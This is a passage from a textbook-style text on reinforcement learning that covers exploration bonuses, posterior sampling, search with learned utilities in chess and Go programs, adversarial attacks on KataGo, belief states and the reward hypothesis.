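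A polynomial number of tries can still be enormous. The proof requires at least (4NTRmax/ε)³ tries of each action in each state, where N is the number of states. With ten states, T = 10, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 64 billion tries. In practice, a designer has to use a much smaller number, which the proof doesn't cover.

### Bonuses that shrink with experience

Instead of switching abruptly from "best possible" to the estimate, an agent can add a bonus that shrinks as it gains experience. For a choice among actions in a single state, Chen and colleagues give the optimistic estimate as

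average reward so far + √(2 ln(M²/δ) / n)

where M is the total number of steps, n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and δ sets how cautious the bonus is. The formula assumes that the random part of each reward has a standard deviation of 1. The bonus is large enough that the true average is very unlikely to be above the optimistic estimate.

Suppose M = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. An action with an average of 0.6 after 400 tries gets a bonus of 0.28, for a total of 0.88. An action with an average of 0.2 after 25 tries gets a bonus of 1.14, for a total of 1.34, so the agent takes the second action next. The number of tries needed to rule out an inferior action is roughly proportional to 1/gap², where the gap is how much worse the action is on average. An action worse by 0.1 therefore needs about 100 times as many tries as one worse by 1.

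With many states, the agent can add such bonuses when it calculates utilities from its learned model. The Bellman equation then passes each bonus back to earlier states, which gives the agent a reason to head for states it knows little about. In the boat example, an optimistic agent assumes that the chest contains treasure and learns the best policy within N episodes.

Researchers often measure exploration by regret, the total reward that an agent gives up compared with the best policy. For UCB-VI, a method of this kind, Chen and colleagues show that regret over K episodes grows in proportion to

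√(SAH³K)

apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. The average loss per episode therefore halves each time the number of episodes quadruples, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. However, the guarantee reaches this rate only after about S³AH³ episodes. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that is 32 billion episodes. Later methods aim to shorten or remove this wait.

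### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling uses probabilities instead of bonuses. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible model of the world, and updates it with experience to get a posterior. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one model at random from the posterior, calculates the best policy for that model and follows it until the episode ends.

Suppose an agent knows that action X gives a reward of 0.5, and thinks action Y is equally likely to have a success rate of 70 percent or 30 percent. If its first try of Y fails, the probability of the higher rate drops to 0.3. Y's expected reward is now 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so a greedy agent would abandon it. With posterior sampling, the agent still has a 30 percent chance of trying Y in the next episode. If Y has succeeded in seven of ten tries, the probability of the higher rate is about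 97 percent, and the agent takes Y almost every time.

The agent has to keep each model it draws for a while. In the boat example, half of the models have treasure in the chest, and the agent heads for the chest throughout the episodes that use them. It can expect to learn the best policy within 2N episodes. If it drew a new model before every move, it would keep changing course, and reaching the chest would again take about 2ᴺ episodes.

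William Thompson proposed posterior sampling in 1933 for choosing between treatments, and Malcolm Strens applied it to reinforcement learning in 2000. In *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013), Osband, Van Roy and Russo proved one of the first limits on the regret of a method not based on optimism. Posterior sampling did far better than UCRL2, a well-known optimistic algorithm, in the computational tests in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016). It also needs to solve only one model per episode, whereas many optimistic methods must search a set of plausible models.

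Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, settled the open question of whether the simple, unmodified method can match the best possible regret. They proved that it does, with the same √(SAH³K) rate as UCB-VI and for any prior. The proof starts from the fact that, given the data so far, the drawn model and the true model have the same probability distribution, so the best achievable return is the same in both on average. The agent's expected loss is therefore the expected difference between what its policy would earn in the drawn model and what it earns in the real world. This difference shrinks as the agent collects data.

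The proof assumes that the agent can draw from the exact posterior and solve the drawn model exactly. The regret is also an average over the worlds that the prior describes. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the agent can still learn slowly in some of those worlds.

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes an agent that replaces the posterior with a written summary of what a language model knows about its environment and what is still uncertain. In experiments, the agent still explored efficiently, as the original method does. But a written summary has no exact probabilities, so the proofs for the original method don't apply to the agent.

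### Measuring uncertainty with neural networks

An agent that stores its estimates in a table can count how often it has tried each action, but a neural network's estimates don't show how much experience they are based on.

One solution is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random weights or learn from differently altered copies of the data. Their estimates tend to be similar where there is plenty of data and to differ elsewhere. The agent can choose one network at random for each episode and act greedily on its estimates. This approximates posterior sampling, but the agent samples utility functions instead of models.

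Another solution is to give the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states, using a second network to estimate how familiar each state is. Osband and colleagues point out that this works only if the network's measure of similarity suits the task. If the network treats two rooms as the same because they look alike, the agent may ignore one it has never entered. The agent may also waste time on irrelevant differences if the network treats every new pattern of light as novel.

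A third solution is a filter that keeps a mean and a variance for each weight, such as the Kalman filter engineers use to track moving objects. It makes large corrections when an estimate is uncertain and small ones when the data are noisy. For a single number with variance 1 and measurements with variance 0.25, the first correction moves the estimate 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 percent, of the way to the measurement. The variance then falls to 0.2, so the next correction moves it only 44 percent of the way. The agent can use the variance to set a bonus or to draw random utilities.

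In *Generalized Kalman Filter based Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, Arnaoutis, Lutters and Rosić (2026) extended this approach to nonlinear problems. They tested it on a weight attached to a spring, whose true utilities they could calculate. The filter's estimates converged faster than those of ordinary TD learning with a fixed step size, but its variance was less reliable. When the agent also had to choose actions, the true value sometimes fell outside the estimated distribution, partly because the filter assumed fixed utilities while the agent's exploration kept changing them. Rounding and sampling errors also distorted very small variances. The agent explored with the ε-greedy rule, so the results don't show whether the variance would have guided exploration well.

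With larger networks, the uncertainty estimates can make an agent worse. Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, trained networks to approximate a posterior over action utilities, then narrowed it. Performance in simplified Atari games improved as they narrowed it, although in theory the full posterior should work best. This happened even in the game for which they had tuned the full posterior. On the boat task, an ensemble of networks, each trained to find a single best set of weights, also did better than the full posterior.

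The researchers found two likely causes, both related to the standard assumption that a network's weights and its TD errors follow a bell curve. Trained networks had more extreme weights than a bell curve would produce, and a prior with a better shape improved performance. The TD errors also often failed statistical tests for a bell curve.

Too little uncertainty can be worse than too much, because the agent may never try the best action. An agent with too much uncertainty wastes time on bad actions but eventually corrects it. Disagreement among an ensemble's members is therefore useful for deciding what to try, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the probability that an action is safe.

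### When mistakes are too costly

All these methods learn that an action is bad by taking it. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a state in which one action is good and the others lead to a much worse part of the world. An agent without prior knowledge can't be expected to guess the right action the first time, and if it can't return to that state, it can't use what it has learned. Guarantees such as those for Sarsa and R-max are therefore mainly useful in worlds where the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't the case for a robot that can't recover from falling down a staircase.

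Optimism is especially dangerous here, since R-max treats every untested action as the best possible one, which leads the agent to seek it out. Random exploration is dangerous even after the agent has learned what to avoid. If one of ten actions would wreck a robot and ε = 0.1, the robot takes that action with probability 0.01 at each step, so it has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 steps.

An agent can allow for its own random actions by staying away from places where they could do a lot of harm, as Sarsa did near the cliff. In an example by Singh and colleagues with three states and γ = 0.9, one action has a utility of 75.8 and the other 74.9 if the agent never explores. If it explores half the time, the utilities become 58.6 and 58.8, so the second action is slightly better. Allowing for random actions reduces the damage, but the agent still has to experience the bad outcomes to learn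 where they are.

The agent therefore needs another source of knowledge about what is safe to try. Dreamer 4 uses a model learned from recordings, and the π\*0.6 robots use human demonstrations and corrections.

A cautious agent can instead subtract the uncertainty bonus, so that it prefers actions it has good evidence for. With the same M and δ as before, an action with an average of 0.6 after 400 tries scores 0.6 − 0.28 = 0.32. An action with an average of 0.9 after 25 tries scores 0.9 − 1.14 = −0.24. The agent takes the first action, and as long as it does, it gets no new evidence about the second, which may well be better.

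## Searching ahead with a learned utility function

An agent with rough utilities can often choose better by looking several steps ahead before it relies on them. Suppose it has an exact model of its environment. Looking h steps ahead has the same effect as applying h − 1 sweeps of value iteration to the estimates and then choosing greedily. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so Singh and Yee's limit on a greedy agent's loss shrinks to

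2γʰε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, looking ten steps ahead instead of one lowers the limit from 1.8 to 0.70.

Board games usually have no discounting, so this argument doesn't apply to them. Search helps there because it can reach positions that are easier to score, such as those at the end of an exchange of pieces. For this reason, Samuel's checkers program searched further when captures were pending.

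### Carrying scores back up the tree

Suppose a chess program can capture a knight with move X or make a quiet move, Y. If it scores the positions right after these moves, X gets +3 and Y gets 0. The opponent has two replies to each. One reply to X leads to a score of +3, and the other wins the program's queen and leads to −6. The replies to Y lead to +1 and +0.5. The opponent will pick the reply with the lower score each time, so X is worth −6 and Y is worth +0.5, and the program should play Y. The sequence of best moves for both sides is called the principal variation, and the current position gets the score of the position at the end of it.

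In backgammon, the program also has to average over the possible dice rolls. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 of TD-Gammon searched two plies, where a ply is one player's move. For each of its most promising moves, the program found the opponent's best reply to each of the 21 possible rolls and averaged the resulting utilities, weighted by the probability of each roll. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 searched three plies. The search affected only how the program chose moves, not how the network learned.

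Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver measured the benefit of deeper search in *TDLeaf(λ)*, using a similar program called LGammon. With the same network, two-ply search beat one-ply search by 0.25 points per game, a large margin in backgammon, and chose a different move in 24 percent of positions.

### KnightCap

In chess, a small network can't rank moves well by scoring only the positions one move ahead, because too much depends on captures and threats. Chess programs therefore search deeply. The number of positions grows exponentially with depth, so the formula that scores them has to be fast, and most programs of the 1990s used a weighted sum of features.

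In *KnightCap*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver describe a chess program that learned these weights while playing on the internet. Their method, TDLeaf(λ), applies temporal-difference learning to the positions at the ends of the principal variations instead of the positions on the board. Suppose KnightCap is about to lose a bishop. The bishop is still on the board, but it is gone from the position at the end of the principal variation, which produced the score, so the correction should not change the bishop's weight. The error is the difference between the scores of two successive searches, with the game's result replacing the last score.

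KnightCap ignored positive errors unless it had predicted the opponent's move, so that it wouldn't learn from the opponent's blunders as Samuel's program had.

KnightCap started with values for the pieces and all its other weights at zero. Its rating was 1650, typical of a club player. After 308 games in three days, it had reached 2150, the level of a human master. On the usual scale, a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95 percent of the points against them. *TDLeaf(λ)* gives the final rating as 2110 for the same experiment. The ratings have a standard deviation of about 50.

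Further experiments changed one condition at a time:

| What changed | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 308 | Rating rose by about 500 |
| Learned from positions on the board | 300 | Rating rose by about 200 |
| Started with every weight equal to a pawn | More than 1,000 | Rating rose by about 300, from 1250 |
| Learned by self-play | 600 | Scored 11 out of 100 against the internet-trained version |

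Chess has no dice, so KnightCap's self-play games were too similar. Games on the internet were more varied, and most players there preferred opponents of their own strength, so KnightCap met stronger players as it improved. The learned weights were 50 to 100 rating points better than a set written by hand. But faster programs that searched more deeply still beat KnightCap easily. Baxter and colleagues doubted that better weights could fix this, and thought that learning which moves to search was more promising.

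### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and a typical position has roughly 250 legal moves, so a full search only three moves ahead covers more than 15 million positions. Nobody had found a good formula for scoring positions. From 2006, programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which examines promising moves more deeply than others and originally scored new positions by playing random games from them. According to Plaat, these programs had been stuck at about strong amateur level for years when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016.

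AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, learned only from self-play. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Both AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use a single neural network that outputs a utility v, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and a probability for each legal move. In Go, the stones on the board alone are not a complete state, so the network's input includes recent positions as well as the current one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that the network needs these to detect ko, a situation in which the rules forbid a player to recapture at once.

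The search builds a tree by repeating three steps:

1. It starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree. In each position s, it chooses the move a with the highest value of Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).
2. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree, it adds the position and runs the network on it once.
3. It carries the network's utility back up to the start and updates the average for each move along the way. The sign changes at every ply, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

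Q(s,a) is the average of the utilities the search has found so far below move a, and P(s,a) is the network's probability for the move. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has chosen the move from s, N(s) is the total for all moves from s, and c is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus, like those for uncertain actions, but it is larger for moves to which the network gives a higher probability.

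Suppose c = 1 and the search has passed through a position 100 times. It chose move A 81 times, with an average utility of 0.2 and a network probability of 0.6. It chose move B 19 times, with an average of 0.1 and a probability of 0.4. The formula gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 10/82 = 0.27 for A and 0.1 + 0.4 × 10/20 = 0.30 for B, so the search tries B next. If the new position below B has a utility of −0.5, B's average falls to (19 × 0.1 − 0.5)/20 = 0.07.

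Minimax would carry back a single position's score, so one bad estimate could decide the move. Averaging reduces the effect of such errors. As the search continues, it visits the best moves more and more often, and the averages approach the minimax scores.

AlphaGo Zero repeated these steps 1,600 times for each move in self-play, then chose a move according to how often the search had tried each one. Every position became a training example with two targets: the share of visits each move had received, π(a), and the final result z, which was +1 or −1. Apart from a penalty on large weights, training minimises

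(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the network's probability for move a. The first term makes this a form of direct utility estimation. The second term trains the network to imitate the search. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so imitating it improves the network, and a better network improves the next search. During self-play, the program also mixed random noise into the probabilities at the top of the tree, so that it would sometimes try moves the network rated as unlikely.

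DeepMind tested the final AlphaGo Zero network with and without search. With search, its rating was 5,185. When the program played the network's most probable move without searching, its rating was 3,055, below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee Sedol. Search during play therefore added 2,130 points, on a scale where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three games in four. This difference doesn't include search's contribution to training, because the network tested without search had also learned from millions of search results.

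### MuZero: searching in a learned model

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a model instead. One part of its network turns the observation into a latent state, as in Dreamer. Another predicts the next latent state and the reward for a given action, and a third predicts the utility and the action probabilities. MuZero then searches much as AlphaZero does, but through latent states.

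MuZero's model learns to predict only rewards, utilities and the search's choices over the next few steps. It doesn't learn to reproduce its observations, as Dreamer's does. When the search carries a utility back along a path, it discounts the utility by γ at each step and adds the predicted reward. If the model predicts rewards of 0 and 1, followed by a state with a utility of 4, the result with γ = 0.9 is 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 4 = 4.14.

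MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it in Go, and set a new record on 57 Atari games. In Go, it continued to improve when given much more search time than in training. In Atari, longer searches helped much less, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 repetitions per move. DeepMind's researchers suggested that the Atari model was less accurate, which would make long searches less useful.

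### How an adversary beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. Researchers measure its search in visits, the number of times it repeats the search steps for each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that without search KataGo plays like one of the top 100 European players, and that with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

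Researchers trained another program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run this network on any position but had no access to the weights. The adversary would have lost every early game against the full program, so it first played an old version of KataGo that didn't search, then moved on to newer versions and more search.

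The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then blocked such passes and trained a new adversary with about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

This adversary found a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it.

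| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped, but even 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on a powerful home computer, didn't prevent most of the losses. The adversary used only 600 visits per move and was generally weak enough for amateurs to beat.

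KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring, when it was far too late to recover. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, KataGo can remain confident many moves after its position has become hopeless.

Search relies on the same network to score the positions it reaches. If the capture lies beyond the end of the search, the network overrates all of these positions in the same way, and averaging can't remove an error they share. Shared errors did little harm in TD-Gammon, because they cancelled out when it compared moves. In KataGo, they let a move that loses the ring score as well as one that saves it.

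The weakness extends beyond a single program or sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The adversary also beat two other superhuman programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

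In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about later work on the attack, KataGo's developer attributes the weakness to a lack of data, since ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play and what the network learns about other groups doesn't transfer well enough to them. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, the developer suggests that the network may count the empty points around a group by passing information from stone to stone. This would work in over 99.9 percent of cases but could go wrong when the stones form a loop. The developer was a little over 70 percent confident in this explanation.

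### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with ring-shaped groups. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version using only 32 visits. But after further training against the defended program, the adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

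| Defended program | Attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
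| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helps a lot in some of these cases. *Beyond the Board* reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version of KataGo fell from 65 percent at 4,096 visits to 27 percent at 65,536. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones and can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo's developer describes this as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which search can correct more easily than a misjudged ring.

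Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on, but slightly different rings, which people find no harder to handle, defeated it again. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries to find these attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computation, or training against a population of opponents.

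Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tried a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It reduced the adversary's success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 percent in tests with 30 games from each of 24 openings. Both networks had learned from human games. The researchers didn't train the existing adversary further against the new network, so the result is much weaker evidence of a lasting defence. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer lost only 2.5 percent of its games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but 78 percent to a retrained one, even with far more search.

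The KataGo project switched its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026. Its announcements describe them as stronger and more efficient but give no results against ring attacks. The 2024 transformer failed against these attacks, so the change may not have solved the problem.

### Theorem provers and other uses

Mathematical proof suits this kind of search because the model is exact. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a state is a list of statements that still need proof, and an action is a proof step. Lean checks each step and returns the statements that remain. DeepMind's AlphaProof searches using a learned utility and a network that suggests steps. Each step has a reward of −1, so the utility estimates how many steps are left. If a step splits a statement into several parts, AlphaProof has to prove them all, and the search carries back the utility of the hardest part. For example,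 parts with utilities of −3 and −8 give −8, before counting the step itself.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, solved five of six at the 2025 Olympiad. Like AlphaProof, it searched with a network that supplied both probabilities and utilities. Another part of Aristotle wrote informal proofs and broke them into smaller statements.

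Other provers don't use learned utilities. BFS-Prover, from ByteDance, extends whichever partial proof has the highest average probability under its language model. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes whole proofs and uses Lean to check them. In 2025 it solved 88.9 percent of the problems in miniF2F, a standard test set, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. When checking a complete proof takes little computation, generating many proofs can be easier than judging unfinished ones.

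DeepSeek's researchers also tried AlphaZero-style search for general reasoning in text while developing their R1 model, but gave it up. Text has far more possible continuations than a game has moves, and the researchers found it hard to train a network to judge partial answers reliably.

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, still searches with minimax, but it scores positions with a small neural network instead of a handwritten formula. A large enough network can also learn much of what a search finds. Ju and colleagues cite a transformer that learned to choose moves from games annotated by Stockfish. It plays without searching, but its training depended on Stockfish's searches.

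## Utilities that depend on the history

Many agents can't rely on the current observation alone, either because part of the state is hidden or because their goal depends on their own past. AlphaGo Zero, for example, needs recent positions to detect ko. A robot's camera may not show whether a coffee grinder is full, and a reward may matter less to an agent that has already collected a lot.

In both cases, the agent can attach utilities to its history, meaning everything it has observed and done, in order. *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (Wang and Li, 2025) proves that any decision problem becomes a Markov decision process if the entire history counts as the state. But an agent with 4 actions and 10 possible observations has 40 possibilities at each step, which makes about 100 million possible histories after five steps. It will rarely see the same long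 history twice, so it has to work out which parts of the history are worth keeping.

### Belief states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state. In Sutton and Barto's definition (*Partial Observability*), the model includes the probability of each observation o after action a has led to state s′, written here as P(o|s′,a). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought this approach from operations research into AI.

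The agent can summarise its history in a belief state, b, which gives the probability of each hidden state. After an action and an observation, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = P(o|s′,a) × Σₛ P(s′|s,a) b(s) / P(o|b,a)

The sum is the probability of s′ after the action, before the agent observes o. The factor P(o|s′,a) raises the probability of states that make the observation likely. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

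Suppose a robot is 90 percent sure that its grinder is full. Making a cup of coffee empties a full grinder with probability 0.2, so the probability that it is still full falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The robot then weighs the grinder on a scale that is right 85 percent of the time, and the scale indicates "empty". The new probability is

0.15 × 0.72 / (0.15 × 0.72 + 0.85 × 0.28) = 0.31

The belief contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. The agent can therefore treat the belief as an ordinary state, and the Bellman equation holds for beliefs.

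### Why the best utility is convex

Suppose the robot has one cup left to make. Using the grinder as it is earns 10 if it is full and −10 if it is empty. Refilling it first earns 2 either way. If b is the probability that the grinder is full, using it as it is has an expected reward of 20b − 10, so the best utility is the larger of 2 and 20b − 10. The graph of this utility against b is flat up to b = 0.6 and then rises. It is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below it.

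The same is true for any finite number of steps. A complete plan specifies the first action and what to do after each possible sequence of observations. A plan's expected return is the average of its returns from each hidden state, weighted by the belief, so its graph is a straight line (or a flat plane, with more than two states). The best utility at each belief is the height of the highest of these finitely many lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex.

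Convexity means that free information never lowers the expected utility. At b = 0.5, the robot's best utility is 2. If it weighs the grinder first, its belief moves to 0.85 or 0.15 with equal probability. The utilities of these beliefs are 7 and 2, an average of 4.5, so the robot should weigh the grinder if doing so reduces its utility by less than 2.5. It doesn't need an exploration bonus, because the utilities of beliefs already include the benefit of the information.

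This is difficult because there are so many plans. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and about 14 million for four. Algorithms can discard plans that are not the best at any belief, but Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, found the existing exact methods highly inefficient. The belief can also be too large. If the hidden state consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, the belief contains a probability for each of about a million states. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller consider learning on belief states promising for small problems but intractable for large ones, unless the agent uses an approximate belief. Updating the belief also requires a model of the transitions and observations, which a learning agent usually lacks.

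### Trees that grow where memory helps

An agent without a model can use its last few observations as the state. However, *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* points out that using more observations than necessary increases the number of states exponentially, while using too few makes different situations look the same. Most tasks also need more memory at some moments than at others.

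Andrew McCallum, at the University of Rochester, developed methods that add memory only where it improves predictions of reward. He presented one of them, Utile Suffix Memory, in *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State* (1995). Its successor, U-Tree, can also ignore irrelevant parts of each observation.

U-Tree stores action utilities in the leaves of a tree. Each fork checks one feature at one moment, such as whether the agent was looking at a truck two steps ago. The agent finds its current state by following the matching branches down to a leaf. The tree starts as a single leaf, so at first the agent treats all situations alike. The agent records its experience and tries dividing each leaf by other features and earlier moments. It makes a division permanent if a statistical test shows that the expected returns on the two sides differ.

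In McCallum's *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated car learned to weave through traffic on a four-lane highway. The agent steered but didn't control its speed, and it saw only what it was looking at. Its reward at each step was −10 if it was scraping a slower truck, −1 if a faster truck was honking behind it, and 0.1 otherwise. There were over 2,500 possible sensor readings, and some situations required a memory of three steps. A fixed window of that length would have about 16 billion states, but U-Tree needed only 143. It also drove better than a policy that an expert spent two hours writing, though this was the only comparison McCallum reported in the paper.

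### Recurrent networks and transformers

Recurrent networks replace the tree with a list of numbers, the hidden state. After each observation, the network calculates a new list from the old list and the observation. Further layers turn the list into utilities or a policy. Designers usually train these layers together with the recurrent layers.

Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, tested whether the memory needs training. They left the recurrent units at their random starting weights and trained only the layers around them. They compared a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which calculates at each step how much of its memory to overwrite, with a linear recurrent unit (LRU), which multiplies each number in its memory by a fixed factor and adds the new input. The table gives the return with untrained units as a share of the return with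 trained ones.

| Tasks | GRU | LRU |
|---|---|---|
| 18 small tasks with hidden information | 89% | 101% |
| Seven simulated robot-control settings | 92% | 95% |
| Four games played from images | 95% | 111% |

The linear recurrent unit (LRU) shows why random weights can work. If a number in its memory is multiplied by 0.99 at each step, an input still has 37 percent of its original effect on that number after 100 steps. Other factors make inputs fade faster or slower, so the trained layers can extract information about what happened and when. In a test of remembering one bit from the start of an episode, the trained LRU was always right with delays of up to 512 steps, and the untrained LRU with delays of up to 256. The limit was 128 steps for both the trained and untrained GRU. But random memory isn't always enough, since Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which untrained recurrent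 networks failed at counting tasks.

Transformers keep the past observations themselves and compare them with each other, so a history of 1,000 steps requires about a million comparisons. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* attributes transformers' modest impact on reinforcement learning partly to this computation, although language models, which use the text so far as their history, are a major exception. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Ni and colleagues that transformers remember well but don't correctly assign credit to past actions. For example, an agent may remember picking up a key 500 steps ago but not learn that doing so let it open the door.

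Methods also differ in what they train the memory to do. Many train it to predict the next observation. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) argue that accurate prediction can require a large memory that is hard to learn. Their method treats each change to the memory as a choice, like an action, and makes that change more likely if a high return follows. It outperformed two prediction-based methods in five test environments. The paper proves only that the method approaches a point where small adjustments stop helping, and the memory at that point may not be the best possible one.

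### Preferences over whole histories

A perfect memory doesn't help if the rewards don't express what the agent is supposed to achieve. To find out which aims rewards can express, theorists start with preferences between histories. People state such preferences when they compare recorded segments of behaviour to train a reward model. Because actions have uncertain results, the preferences must also cover lotteries over histories, such as a 70 percent chance of one history and a 30 percent chance of another.

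The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires four things of these preferences:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred.
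- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility u(h) for each history h such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique except that one can multiply them all by the same positive number or add the same constant to them all.

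*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows how to construct utilities that depend on the history. For example, a robot's histories might end with coffee on time, late coffee or spilt coffee, in order of preference. Coffee on time has a utility of 1 and spilt coffee has a utility of 0. If late coffee is exactly as good as a 70 percent chance of coffee on time and a 30 percent chance of a spill, its utility is 0.7. The robot should then prefer late coffee to an even chance of the other two, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

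The theorem allows the utilities of different histories to be unrelated. Setting each step's reward to the change in u always converts such utilities into rewards, since the changes add up to the final utility. But each reward may then depend on the whole history so far, whereas the Bellman equations for states need rewards that depend only on the latest step.

### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly which conditions make this true for rewards that depend only on the latest step (*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, 2022).

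They add a fifth axiom to the four above. Let t be a single transition (an observation and an action), and let t·A be the lottery A with t placed before every history in it. The axiom requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, for each t, such that these two lotteries are equally good for all A and B:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

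Writing out the expected utilities and rearranging them gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [ u(A) − u(B) ]

An earlier step can therefore shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse their order. If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, and r(t) is the utility of t alone, the equation becomes, for any history h,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the relation between a return, the next reward and the later return, except that the discount can depend on the transition. For example, if r(t) = 1, γ(t) = 0.5 and two continuations have utilities of 10 and 4, the complete histories have utilities of 6 and 3. A constant γ(t) below 1 gives ordinary discounting. When γ(t) = 0, nothing after t affects the utility, as at the end of an episode. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if such rewards and discounts exist, and they provide a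 version of the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

The result rules out any goal for which the past changes how the agent ranks possible futures, such as wanting whichever meal one didn't have yesterday. It also rules out steps that make what follows matter more. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a weaker axiom, which requires only that the past never reverse the ranking, and get the same formula with a positive multiplier that may exceed 1.

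### Two goals that no reward expresses

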